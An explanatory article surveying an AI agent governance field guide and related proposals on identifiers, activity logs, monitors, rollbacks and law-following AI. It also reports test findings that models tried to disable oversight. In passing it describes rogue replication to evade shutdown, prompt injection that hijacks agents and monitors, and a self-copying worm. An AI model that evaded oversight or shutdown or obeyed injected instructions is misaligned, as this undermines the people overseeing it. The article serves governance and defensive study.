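# Rida Fayyaz and the IAPS field guide to AI agent governance: related work and reception

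## What the field guide says and who wrote it

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* is a 2025 report on how companies, governments and researchers could manage the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little step-by-step human instruction. Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz wrote it, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published it. IAPS works largely on AI and national security, and describes itself in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* as a nonpartisan think tank. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, dates the guide to 17 April 2025 in a footnote. The authors also posted it on arXiv, a server for research papers, that May.

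The guide introduces a young field and contains no original experiments. Its authors read the literature, interviewed experts and organized the proposals they found into a single scheme of their own. Most of the proposals come from other people, including researchers at OpenAI and the governance researcher Alan Chan.

According to IAPS's short biography, *Rida Fayyaz*, Fayyaz has a background in engineering and spent seven years in technical project management at Tesla and Apple before moving into policy. She holds a master's in public policy from the University of California, Berkeley. For her thesis, she worked with The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, on a roadmap for engaging with US federal policymaking on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The guide does not state which parts she, Kraprayoon and Williams each wrote.

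### What makes a system an agent

Most current agents are built around a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. On its own, the model only returns output, usually text. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. With it, the model can search a website or run code, look at the result and choose the next step. The guide also lists planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones and revising the plan as needed) and collaboration with other agents as core components.

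Agency, on this account, comes in degrees. The authors draw on earlier papers for three marks of a more agentic system:

- **Complexity of goals and environment.** The system can pursue long-term, loosely specified goals in an open-ended setting.
- **Directness of impact.** It changes things in the world itself, where a less agentic system only gives a person information to act on.
- **Adaptability.** It copes with novel or unexpected circumstances.

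An image classifier has little agency by these measures, while Operator, a computer-using agent that OpenAI previewed in January 2025, has much more.

Much of the debate about agent governance concerns what each party involved with an agent should do. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and runs the agent, and the user gives it tasks. Service providers run the outside tools it uses, such as a payment system. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, who is often the user.

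The field guide gives four reasons why agents need governance of their own, on top of the rules for AI in general. First, an agent can do a complicated job for someone who never learns how it did the job, or whether it did it at all. That makes old questions about loyalty, authority and liability more pressing than they are with a chatbot. Second, agents act through outside tools, and each tool is another point where someone can restrain them. Third, agents interact, so they can collude, clash or spread an attack. The guide's example is Morris II, a demonstration worm made of a self-copying instruction that AI email assistants pass on without detecting it. Finally, agents might do some of the governing themselves, by monitoring other agents and stepping in faster than any human overseer could. The second and fourth reasons are as much opportunities as dangers.

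The guide opens with two invented futures that differ mainly in the decisions people made beforehand. In "Agent-Driven Renaissance", only agents with a unique identifier may trade on financial platforms, and users, deployers and regulators can check automatic logs for odd behaviour. In "Agents Run Amok", agents that nobody oversees any longer keep thousands of shell companies running and buy up abandoned strip malls, while the police often cannot shut down an agent even after catching it breaking the law. The guide does not present either future as the most likely.

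### Four groups of risk

Malicious use comes first in the guide and covers disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of biological research. The argument is that a capable agent could carry out an entire harmful task for someone who lacks the skill to do any step of it, whereas someone who gets instructions from a chatbot still has to do the work.

The field guide's examples of accidents and loss of control range from the mundane to the speculative. In a mundane case, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after paying full fare, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. In the most speculative cases, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This could happen gradually, as organisations hand over decisions, lose the staff who knew how to make them, and find going back too expensive. It could also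 happen through "rogue replication", in which agents obtain computing power, copy themselves onto it and evade shutdown.

The field guide acknowledges that some people find such scenarios implausible and that the agents of early 2025 seemed unlikely to bring them about, but it argues for watching the warning signs anyway. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had found that several leading models tried to disable oversight in tests. The models had been prompted to pursue their goal strongly, so the results are better evidence that they can do this than that they tend to.

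An agent's added components create security risks. A website can hide instructions that hijack an agent reading it. False entries in an agent's memory can make it treat an attacker as an authorised user, and one compromised agent may infect others.

The remaining group, "other systemic risks", covers risks that arise only once agents are common. They include mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors. Governments may also need less public support because agents do their surveillance and repression for them. Another risk is "hyperswitching", in which AI assistants move millions of customers from one firm to another at once over a small difference in price, with effects like those of a bank run.

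### Five kinds of intervention

In the guide, an agent intervention is any technical, policy or legal measure that prevents or manages risks from agents. Technical measures work at one of three layers. The model layer is the foundation model itself. The system layer is the scaffolding and other components connecting the model to users and tools. The ecosystem layer is everything outside the agent that it interacts with, such as web browsers, payment systems and other agents. This layer includes agent infrastructure, which is shared systems that shape how agents interact with the world, such as identification or ways to undo actions. Policy and legal measures add rules and norms. For example, a law might require every agent to carry an identifier, or officials might issue guidance telling deployers to get a person's approval for payments above a set limit.

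The layers show where a measure applies. The guide's central taxonomy sorts measures into five categories by the outcome they should produce.

**Alignment** measures make an agent behave consistently with its principal's values, intentions and interests, and give people grounds for trusting that it does. The authors expect this work to fall mostly to developers, because it usually happens while they train the model, though users of open-source models could alter the result with further training. One example is matching an agent's appetite for risk to its user's. In the guide's illustration, a fictional financial adviser called FinanceBuddy learns that a freelance designer is moderately conservative and keeps most of his money in stable investments during a boom. (It learns this from a questionnaire at set-up, which sits a little awkwardly with the claim about training.)

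The case for treating agents separately is strong in this category. The field guide cites evidence that models which refuse harmful requests as chatbots do so less reliably when they run as agents. It also cites a simulation by Hammond and colleagues of two self-driving cars, both programmed to drive safely, one following American conventions for giving way and the other Indian ones. The cars crashed in 77.5% of runs. Each car drove safely by its own conventions, so aligning agents one at a time would not have prevented the crashes.

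**Control** measures are external constraints that keep an agent within set boundaries, whatever it is inclined to do. They are a backup for cases where alignment has failed or an attacker has interfered. Deployers would build most of them in, service providers could limit access to their own systems, and users could approve some actions personally. Rollback infrastructure, for example, would let someone void or undo an agent's action after a malfunction, much as a bank can void a fraudulent transaction.

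**Visibility** is information about who uses agents, where, why and how, and about what the agents do. The guide's visibility category covers any measure that lets people observe and understand an agent's behaviour, capabilities and actions. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent or its actions that shows what the agent is and who is behind it. An activity log is a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can use to trace what happened. Several parties share this work. Developers can test for capabilities, deployers see inputs and outputs by default, and service providers see the requests that reach them.

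In the accompanying story, a writer called Sarah clicks an icon in an email header and learns that her prospective client is an AI marketing agent. This works only if the sender's agent is honestly labelled. Senders with something to hide have little reason to do that, so identifiers would probably need to be backed by a law or by platforms that reject unlabelled agents.

**Security and robustness** measures protect agents from outside threats, keep data confidential and intact, and keep agents working reliably in adverse conditions. The guide does not assign this category to any one party, but its example of access control suggests that whoever releases the agent would be in charge. In that example, "Zer0", an invented agent that finds unknown software flaws, goes first to vetted security experts, who use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. More researchers get it after a fixed period,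 and the public eventually gets a version with some functions disabled.

**Societal integration** covers liability rules, access schemes and other institutions that fit agents into society. Legislators, courts and standards bodies would do much of this work, which also depends on industry practice. The guide includes it because technical measures do not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Existing law relies on whether a person could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to apply to an agent that acts against the intentions of both its user and its developer. The prospect of punishment also does not deter an agent as it deters people. In the guide's story, an advertising agent called AdGent pursues engagement and places a financial firm's adverts on extremist websites. Under the liability process, the developer is found to have tested the agent inadequately and has to compensate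 the firm.

The guide's categories overlap. It describes "law-following AI", in which developers align an agent to a body of law, as alignment work but lists it under societal integration. The guide acknowledges that one measure can serve several purposes, and it calls its taxonomy only one way of classifying the field and "not meant to be comprehensive".

The field guide describes most of its measures as "largely untested", and its stories of them working are fictional. It does not rank the measures or estimate how much risk any of them would remove, so it gives a policymaker with a limited budget little basis for choosing among them. Some measures support each other, as when a log makes a liability rule easier to apply. But according to the guide, visibility and control can conflict with privacy and security, and the activity log is the clearest example. A log detailed enough to reconstruct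 an accident also records the user's affairs in detail, which makes it worth stealing. The guide's partial answer is to vary the level of detail with the risk of the activity and the privacy concerns it raises.

### The capability figures, then and now

The urgency of governing agents depends on what they can do, and the guide's account of this has aged fastest. Its table of test results dates from December 2024. (A note in the appendix says December 2025, evidently an error, since the guide came out eight months before that.) On WebArena, a test of navigating websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents matched people on tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, but completed under 20% of those that take a person an hour or more.

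The authors attribute much of this to unreliability. If an agent has some chance of failing at each step and one error ruins the plan, long plans rarely succeed. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a hundred-step plan only about 37% of the time.

The guide gives evidence that AI agents were improving quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it lists a score of 33.2% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a reported 71.7% for one built on the newer o3. It also cites a trend from Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*: the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every seven months. The researchers measure this length as a 50% time horizon. They time human experts on a set of tasks, then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success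 to the time the humans needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was about 110 minutes for o3, which METR added to its published measurements the day before the guide appeared.

By November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week. METR published new measurements that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At the guide's seven-month pace, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to only about 12 hours by then.

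Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time, four months, for METR's original chart. That pace would have led to a time horizon of roughly 50 hours, close to what happened. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, having warned in May 2026 that its existing set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, the field guide argued that capabilities were outrunning governance, and the trend it used as support understated how fast capabilities were growing.

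METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, and that the agent usually works several times faster than a person. A week-long horizon does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria that a computer can check. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it well. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

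The November update tested this weakness directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The field guide had already warned that benchmarks need clearly defined problems with checkable answers, and so may overstate how well agents would perform in real work.

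The guide cites a forecast by other researchers that, by the end of December 2026, agents will score 90% or more on SWE-bench, Cybench (professional-level cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (open-ended problems in machine-learning research). According to the guide, the forecasters allowed much more room for delay than for early success, with a possible delay of two to three years on SWE-bench and Cybench and up to eight on RE-Bench. They also projected a score of 55% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, depending on how much effort goes into drawing out a model's abilities. The o3 agent had reportedly passed 55% before the guide was published.

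METR's results are strong evidence against the long delays. Some of its original tasks came from RE-Bench, where human experts worked in eight-hour attempts, and models now have an even chance of finishing tasks about five times that long. But this time horizon measures something different from a 90% score on a fixed set of problems, so it is not enough to confirm that agents have met the forecast on all three tests.

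## What the guide took from OpenAI and from Alan Chan's work

Many of the guide's measures had already appeared in a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, or in papers that Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, led over the following year or so. The earlier texts are narrower in scope than the guide, but they discuss in more detail who would have to implement the measures and what could go wrong.

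### OpenAI's seven practices

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses an example to introduce the problem of assigning responsibility for an agent's mistakes. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have denied an unreliable agent access to money, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Since any of them could have prevented the mistake, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on baseline practices for each party, so that after an accident people can see who failed to follow them.

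Like the guide, OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" treats agency, which it calls "agenticness", as a matter of degree, and it gives it four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which it can achieve them, so a program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess. The third component is adaptability, and the fourth is independent execution, which is how far the system gets without a person stepping in.

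The paper divides duties among developer, deployer and user, as the guide later does, but acknowledges that these roles can overlap. If a small company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's models and tools, OpenAI is the developer and both companies are deployers. Responsibility can also depend on the setting. More of it may fall on the user when a hospital doctor uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the deployer when a company sells the same agent to the public as an app.

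Three of the seven practices apply mainly before the agent acts. The deployer or user should test whether the agent suits the task. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service, tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. But an agent that does each step reliably may still fail to chain them together, and the authors know of few better checks than running the whole agent in realistic conditions.

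Deployers can also forbid some actions and require the user's approval for others, such as a large, irreversible payment. But people who have to approve many actions do it quickly and may not understand what they are approving. An agent might also get around a ban by emailing someone and persuading them to do the forbidden thing.

The third practice is for developers to give agents sensible default behaviour, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money and asking when instructions are unclear. But an agent that asks too often is tiresome to use, and its questions may lead users to reveal private information.

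To help people follow what an agent is doing, deployers can show users its reasoning and a ledger of its actions. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and it can run to thousands of words per action. A second AI system can act as a monitor and read all this for the user. Using the same model for both may double the running cost, but a smaller monitor may miss problems. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor.

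The last two practices concern tracing an agent and stopping it. Each agent could have a unique identifier that leads back to its user, and a bank could require it before a transaction. Criminals would have strong reasons to fake these identifiers, and an identifier would not help the victim of an attacker who used an agent behind the scenes to develop a hacking tool.

Users should also be able to shut their agents down at any time, with the deployer or the data centre able to do so as a backup. But shutting an agent down can leave a task half finished. If an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and stops after two invitations, two people will expect a meeting that hasn't been fully arranged. The authors suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that notifies the two invitees. For a complicated task, the fallback might also need an agent to carry it out.

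Shavit and colleagues say that the seven practices together would not fully mitigate the risks of 2023's AI systems, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

### Watching agents, and who gets to watch

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, published a month later, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) addressed the narrower question of how outsiders could find out what agents are doing. They assessed three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

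An identifier can be as simple as a line in the header of an agent's request to a website. Its designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing test results for the underlying system, the tools the agent can use and the people behind it. If victims reported a scam, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

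With real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. This suits clear limits, such as a spending cap, because the software has to act immediately. It can also compare agents. For example, many agents raising their prices together could be a sign of collusion, even though a single agent's increase may mean nothing.

Activity logs are for problems that nobody can recognise at the time. The paper gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates for years. A bias in its choices might show only across many hires, so investigators might need the logs long after the agent has stopped running.

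All three measures are easiest when a company runs the agent, because the company already sees its inputs and outputs. They get harder when people download a model and run it on rented or home computers. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud computing companies could look for very large deployments and ask the customers running them for proof that they have visibility measures in place. They also suggest that providers of tools and services could refuse agents that lack an identifier. A bank, for example, might require one before allowing a transfer.

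Neither substitute covers every case. A cloud company can't monitor an agent running on a laptop, and an agent can avoid a service's special channel for software by using the ordinary website as a person would. The service could ask for proof of identity, but it would then collect personal data from its human customers, and an agent might still present forged or stolen documents.

The privacy problem is serious even when everyone behaves honestly. The authors think that if agents handle people's shopping, correspondence and work, information about agents may amount to information about their users. They would collect only as much data as the risk of an activity warrants, and limit access to it afterwards. A researcher might see only summary statistics, while an investigator could get a named person's records after showing a compelling need. Real-time monitoring also helps because it does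 not require stored logs. Some cloud providers already offered business customers a service that monitored for abuse without keeping logs.

The paper treats concentration of power as an equally serious concern. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so requiring them to monitor their customers would mean monitoring much of society. And if banks and websites served only agents from certified deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, even if the deployers' agents worked badly in the user's language. The paper proposes remedies including voluntary standards and free, open-source tools for adding identifiers. Its model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that made it free and automatic for websites to get the certificates used for secure connections. Another option is to let users run unlabelled agents but take the missing label into account if the agents cause harm. The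 paper does not call for introducing any of the measures immediately, and recommends more research on their drawbacks first.

### From identifiers to infrastructure

The follow-up paper on identifiers, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, recommends only limited experiments. According to the paper, the case for IDs is strongest where an AI system could have a large impact, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people. A payment service might slow down agents that show no ID but should still serve them. This milder penalty partly addresses the worry about certified deployers.

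By January 2025, identifiers had become one part of a larger proposal. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare changing an agent's own behaviour to training drivers, and agent infrastructure to building traffic lights and roundabouts. They describe nine kinds of infrastructure, which serve three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and information to an agent or the people behind it. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person, certification backs up claims about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID can carry both kinds of information.
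- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others. Agent channels separate their traffic from everyone else's, and oversight layers let someone step in. Agents can also use communication protocols to work together and commitment devices to make binding agreements.
- **Response** deals with harm through incident reports and rollbacks.

The infrastructure paper also refines the earlier treatment of privacy. An agent can be bound to a person without making that person's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when legally necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The authors still expect some loss of anonymity, which could discourage whistleblowers.

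Their warning about certification draws on an example from the early web. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. A badly run certification scheme for agents could likewise attract the least trustworthy applicants.

Progress since then has been uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the infrastructure paper and calls such infrastructure increasingly important, but finds it less mature at detecting and remedying harm. Identifiers have reached the prototype stage in one field. *AICID* (2026) describes a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, in which each record names the underlying model and the human operator.

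A registry only helps with agents that somebody has registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace the others using a "canary", distinctive content placed where the agent will read it. The company that serves the agent can then search for the canary and find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and canaries based on meaning still worked when people did. Users would not have to reveal their identity all the time, which addresses one of Chan's main concerns. But the method depends on the company doing the search, so it may not work for a model that someone runs at home.

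### What reached the guide

The guide cites OpenAI's paper and two others for its account of what makes a system more agentic. It combines two of OpenAI's characteristics, complexity of goals and complexity of environment, into one and keeps adaptability, but it does not list independent execution separately. Its remaining characteristic, direct impact on the world, matches one of four dimensions in a 2023 paper that Chan also led.

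OpenAI's paper does not appear in the guide's tables of example measures, although several of its practices do. The guide's source for shutdown mechanisms is a 2017 paper on off-switches, and its source for time-outs is a 2024 magazine article. It gives no source for restricting an agent's actions and tools. It cites *IDs for AI Systems* for agent IDs, although Shavit and colleagues had suggested a unique identifier for each agent six months earlier. A survey does not have to cite everyone who has proposed an idea, but readers who follow the guide's references will miss OpenAI's warnings that users may approve actions too hastily and that monitors may be hijacked.

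Chan's influence is much easier to see. The guide cites papers he led for four of its twenty example measures: agent IDs, activity logging, rollback infrastructure and commitment devices. It cites no other lead author for as many. Its definition of scaffolding, its explanation of why visibility matters and its warning that agents may take many consequential actions before a person notices also closely follow the wording of *Visibility into AI Agents*, but the guide doesn't cite the paper at those points.

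Real-time monitoring is the only measure from that paper without its own entry in the guide. The guide mentions it in passing when it says that deployers can run a monitoring system on inputs and outputs, and again as an example of a "control protocol", a procedure for using an agent safely even if it is trying to deceive people. The omission is unfortunate because the guide acknowledges that visibility can conflict with privacy, and real-time monitoring is the measure that can work without a stored log.

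Chan and Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of OpenAI's paper, gave feedback on the guide, though its acknowledgements note that this does not imply their endorsement. The two earlier teams were also in contact. OpenAI's paper follows Chan's 2023 paper in using the term "agentic AI systems", and Chan's visibility paper includes Yonadav Shavit in its acknowledgements.

### A mistaken $5,000 order

Suppose a café owner asks an AI purchasing agent to reorder $50 worth of paper cups, and the agent orders $5,000 worth. One company trained the model, another built and runs the agent, and the order goes through a supplier's website. None of these texts sets binding rules, but it is fairly clear what each would have recommended.

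Before the order, Shavit and colleagues would make the deployer responsible for most of the precautions. The deployer would test the agent on purchases in particular and require the owner's approval above some amount. The developer would already have trained the model to be careful with other people's money. Chan and colleagues would have the deployer attach an identifier to the order, so that the supplier knew an agent was buying and could ask for assurances about it. The guide's closest suggestions are restricting the agent's access to bank accounts and issuing guidance that requires human sign-off on payments above a limit. It does not discuss how to choose the limit or what the owner should see before she approves. Shavit and colleagues do not settle those questions either, but they list them and suggest minimum review times as one way to stop people approving without looking.

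The visibility paper has the most specific proposal for checking the order while it is going through. A monitor would flag any transaction above a set amount and pause it until the deployer confirmed that the owner approved. A fixed threshold is crude, since $5,000 is a lot for a café and very little for a hotel chain. The monitor in OpenAI's paper would compare the order with the owner's request, so it would probably be better at catching a hundredfold error, but it would cost more to run. The owner could also cut off the agent's access to her card. The guide includes a shutdown mechanism and a trusted monitor, but does not specify who should set the threshold or pay for the monitor.

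After the order, the ledger in OpenAI's paper would show the owner what had happened. Logs kept by the deployer and the supplier, as the visibility paper suggests, could show whether she mistyped the amount, the agent misread it, or hidden text on the supplier's page misled it. The infrastructure paper adds a way to report the incident and a rollback to cancel the order. It notes that a rollback makes cancellation possible but doesn't settle when to cancel. That matters here because the supplier may already have printed the café's name on the cups. The guide includes both logs and rollbacks, and adds a liability regime to determine who pays.

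If the owner instead runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, no outside deployer can pause the order or keep a log, and only the supplier and the payment company can demand an identifier or her approval. The visibility paper analyzes cases like this. The guide does not discuss how the lack of an outside deployer would affect its visibility measures.

Software kits for building agents now include some of these safeguards. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's kit records what an agent does and checks its inputs and outputs, Anthropic's has a permission system, and LangGraph saves checkpoints from which a person can interrupt or replay the agent's work. With OpenAI's kit, though, the deployer still has to add enforcement for individual actions, the kind of check that would have stopped the cups.

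### What the guide adds and what it loses

The guide brings together a wider range of measures than either predecessor, and IAPS describes its taxonomy as "a new framework for understanding agent governance solutions". Shavit and colleagues leave out how to protect agents from hijackers. They discuss job losses and races to adopt agents, but their seven practices are not designed to solve those problems. The infrastructure paper excludes widespread unemployment to keep its scope manageable. The guide has a category for security and another for societal integration, which includes schemes to give people broad access to agents.

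Sorting by outcome also changes which measures are grouped together. The infrastructure paper groups rollbacks with incident reports, as measures to use after harm occurs. The guide places them under control, with shutdown mechanisms and limits on an agent's tools. Sorting this way is useful for an official who knows what result she wants but not which technology might achieve it.

The guide gives less detail than its sources about duties and drawbacks. It usually assigns responsibility for a whole category at a time, whereas OpenAI's paper assigns it for each practice and lists the questions that remain open. The guide explains that an ID lets people look up an agent's developer and record, but it omits the infrastructure paper's warning that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable targets.

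The guide also leaves out that paper's most practical advice on where to start. Chan and colleagues decline to rank their proposals, but they note that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, while oversight layers and rollbacks can help even if few others adopt them. A company or government that can adopt only one or two measures therefore has good reason to begin with oversight layers and rollbacks.

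## Other views on governing agents, and where they disagree

The guide starts from the available measures and sorts them by what they should achieve. Other writers start from the law, from the properties of the agent, or from the decisions a company faces when it wants to use one. They disagree about who should be mainly responsible for agents and how soon governments should make rules.

### What lawyers already know about agents

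Economists and lawyers have long studied what goes wrong when people delegate work to others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies both traditions to AI. Kolt, a law professor who also worked with Chan on agent IDs, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

The agent will soon have far more information than the user about what it is doing, which economists call information asymmetry. Authority is also a problem, because the instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits or when the agent should ask for consent. A third problem is loyalty, or whether the agent serves the user's interests. The agent might also hand parts of the job to other agents, which raises the same problems one step further from the user.

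Employers usually manage human agents by rewarding good work, checking on it, and suing or dismissing people who betray their trust. Kolt argues that all of these may fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. A commission motivates a salesperson, but it isn't obvious what would motivate software. A supervisor can't read thousands of actions an hour, let alone work out the reasons for them. Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

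The argument for starting here is that some of these problems would remain even if the technology improved a lot. A more capable agent would be better at making the million dollars, but the instruction still wouldn't specify which methods it is allowed to use.

A loyal agent's principal may want it to do something illegal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse. They focus on agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, because people use computers to commit crimes and such agents could do the same.

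Their legal argument, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates before criticizing, is that the law of agency has always assumed that agents have their own duty to obey the law. An accountant whose boss tells her to falsify the books can go to prison if she does, so she has a reason to refuse. Her duty stops the boss from profiting at other people's expense, and replacing her with software that has no such duty would remove that protection.

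In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments give AI agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. An agent that follows every order would not check its superiors' power the way officials do when they refuse unlawful orders.

The main difficulty is that legislators wrote existing laws for people. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), some actions that are harmless when a person does them could be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many trading agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear what intent means for an AI system. The paper suggests that the law itself may have to change.

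This seems a serious problem for novel conduct and a smaller one for ordinary theft or fraud, where few people would dispute what the law forbids. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". The idea has since attracted more researchers. A 2026 paper by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, has 32 authors, including Alan Chan.

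### Fitting oversight to the agent

A program that fills in forms and an agent that runs a business probably shouldn't face the same rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a paper from the same month as the guide, argue that a single standard would burden some agents needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They describe agents along four dimensions:

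- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can affect its environment.
- **Goal complexity** is how complicated the goals are that it can pursue.
- **Generality** is how wide a range of tasks and domains it can handle.

Each dimension has its own scale. The autonomy scale adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, and starts with a system that can act only as its principal dictates. The four ratings make up an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 and a version of Claude with tools.

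A profile shows differences between agents that a single score would hide. For example, AlphaGo and a Waymo car are both specialists, but a mistake by the car can kill someone. The guide, by contrast, uses the same five categories of measures for every agent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most practical of these documents. IMDA released it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organisations that deploy agents to limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and give users the information and training they need.

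IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. A coding agent that can browse the web and change files, but needs approval at every step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA also separates factors that make a failure worse, such as whether the agent's actions are reversible, from factors that make failure more likely, such as the complexity of the task. It puts access to outside systems in both groups.

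One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, an automation company that built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

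Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licensing. The case study doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes, so it is a good example of how to sort tasks but weak evidence that the sorting prevents harm.

IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, IMDA recommends removing its access, since an agent can fail to follow a prompt. It also says users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions that they don't have themselves. Because people tend to trust a system that has worked well so far, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. This gives deployers a practical way to detect the hasty approvals OpenAI had warned about, since a reviewer who accepts every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

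### Who should carry the main duty

IMDA holds that the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. This view has much in its favour, because the deployer chooses the task, tools and permissions, and can take precautions now without waiting for a new law or technical standard.

But many deployers buy their agents from someone else. IMDA acknowledges that these agents can be hard to observe and control. It tells deployers to ask vendors for disclosures and security features, and to look for another product or narrow the agent's job if the vendor doesn't provide them. The café owner ordering paper cups doesn't have a large bank's power to negotiate those terms. Voluntary guidance also won't do much about a deployer who wants to cause harm.

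Chan's papers on infrastructure point instead to the operators of shared systems. A payment company that can identify agents and reverse their transactions protects the public from careless deployers too. IMDA's own advice depends partly on such systems, because a deployer alone can't solve the problem of identifying agents. IMDA wants every agent to have a unique identity that other parties can verify and trace to a responsible person or department. But it notes that current login systems usually assume a single user, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates other agents.

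Kolt, and O'Keefe and colleagues, give the legal system a larger role. Only legislatures and courts can impose duties on people without their consent and make them pay for the damage. Law-following AI would also shift much of the work to developers, who would have to build agents that refuse to break the law.

The guide doesn't choose among these positions. For ordinary mistakes, the deployer seems the right party to hold accountable first, because it controls what the agent can access. But that accountability means little if outsiders can't find out that something went wrong. They need either shared infrastructure that reveals failures or a law that makes companies disclose them.

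### Rules now, or evidence first

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, wants governments to learn more before they write detailed rules. Its *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (September 2025) sets out 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones on how agents work, what effects they have and which interventions help. It recommends sandboxes and testbeds, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

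The best argument for this approach is that a bad rule can do more harm than a delayed one. For example, a law requiring human approval for every payment might be expensive for companies and result mostly in hasty approvals. The guide acknowledges that its measures are largely untested, which inadvertently supports this argument.

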